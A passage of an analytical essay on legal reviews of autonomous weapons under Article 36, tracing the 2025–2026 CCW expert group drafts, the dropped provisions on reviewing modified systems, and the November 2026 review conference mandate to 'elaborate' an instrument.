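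Goussac and Liivoja call reviews essential both because the law requires them and because they can build confidence between states. The earlier essay had praised transparency as an aid to compliance. They now argue that military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, so reviews are the main way for a state to show others that its systems can operate lawfully. The state need not publish the results, but they suggest it could explain how it conducts reviews, at what points in a system's life, and against which standards.

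The idea has support from states that disagree about a treaty. France proposed in 2020 that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together, and in September 2026 the United States recommended voluntary exchanges on how states implement IHL. But an account of procedure gives limited reassurance, because a state could describe an admirable review process that has never rejected or restricted a weapon, and other states would not know. Publishing how many reviews ended in rejection or in conditions would reveal more without disclosing any design. The proposal still includes no outside examination of reviews comparable to the factory visits that inspectors can make to verify a chemical weapons treaty.

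There is little sign that the essay shaped this debate. Buchan's article covers most of the same questions and cites the 2023 meeting report, but not the essay. Concerns about predictability and human control appear in both the essay and the expert group's drafts, but these were already ICRC positions, so the overlap doesn't show that the essay influenced the drafts. Its influence is clearest in Goussac's own writing, where the 2025 article repeats some of its sentences almost word for word, including the one on how difficult it is to assess a system without an explanation of its outputs.

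### What the expert group agreed

The December 2025 draft contained two provisions on reviews. Under the first, states "should" conduct them when they study, develop, acquire or adopt an autonomous weapon. That is weaker than the obligation in Article 36, although the draft's opening words, "in addition to their legal obligations", protect that obligation. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, asked the group in March to delete those words because it wanted the whole list of measures to become a basis for binding rules. For a state outside Additional Protocol I, the provision would have been a small step forward.

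The second provision was more useful. Under it, states should review any modification that significantly changes how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or what effects it is expected to have. This would probably have applied to the drone that developers retrain to recognise tanks covered in tyres.

The wording changed in the final negotiations. On 3 September 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised text. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had deleted a paragraph that covered the manufacture of autonomous weapons, among other things. He did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Armenia's delegate welcomed that the revised text still included legal reviews.

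The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. At the preparatory meeting the following week, France's delegate listed among the missing elements legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The December draft had included those limits and expressly applied them to real-time machine learning. The US delegate said the group had lacked the time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. The report therefore has no agreed language on either point, and both matter a great deal for weapons that change after their first review.

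Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations, even though it did not reflect all of the group's progress. More than 70 states accepted the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

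The report may also affect which systems need a review. Its description of an autonomous weapon refers to weapons and technological components "operating together", while the December draft required them to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the new phrase could cover a loose network of sensors and software. Article 36 might then apply to a sensor merely because it can feed data to an autonomous weapon. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing, and Sari doubts that states intended the wider result. The report is not binding, so it cannot extend Article 36 by itself, but lawyers who favour broad reviews can now cite it.

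### The November 2026 conference

The expert group left the decision on its next step to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but any state could block it under the consensus rule.

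Løvold's (2026) account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, favours a treaty and relies partly on reports from closed meetings. He writes that by Thursday the United States and Russia had weakened the proposal, and delegations were debating whether a new instrument should mainly clarify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still gave states a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., the text used "elaborate" instead, and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

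The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Løvold calls this a failure, while *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an agency report in The New Indian Express, says it opens a path to an agreement. The mandate permits a treaty but lets a single state block one, so both descriptions are defensible.

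For reviewers, the content of the instrument may matter as much as its legal force. Even a non-binding text could specify which modifications call for a new review, and both France and the United States have asked for more work on that question. A non-binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however, could give a reviewer a reason for caution but not grounds to find a weapon unlawful.
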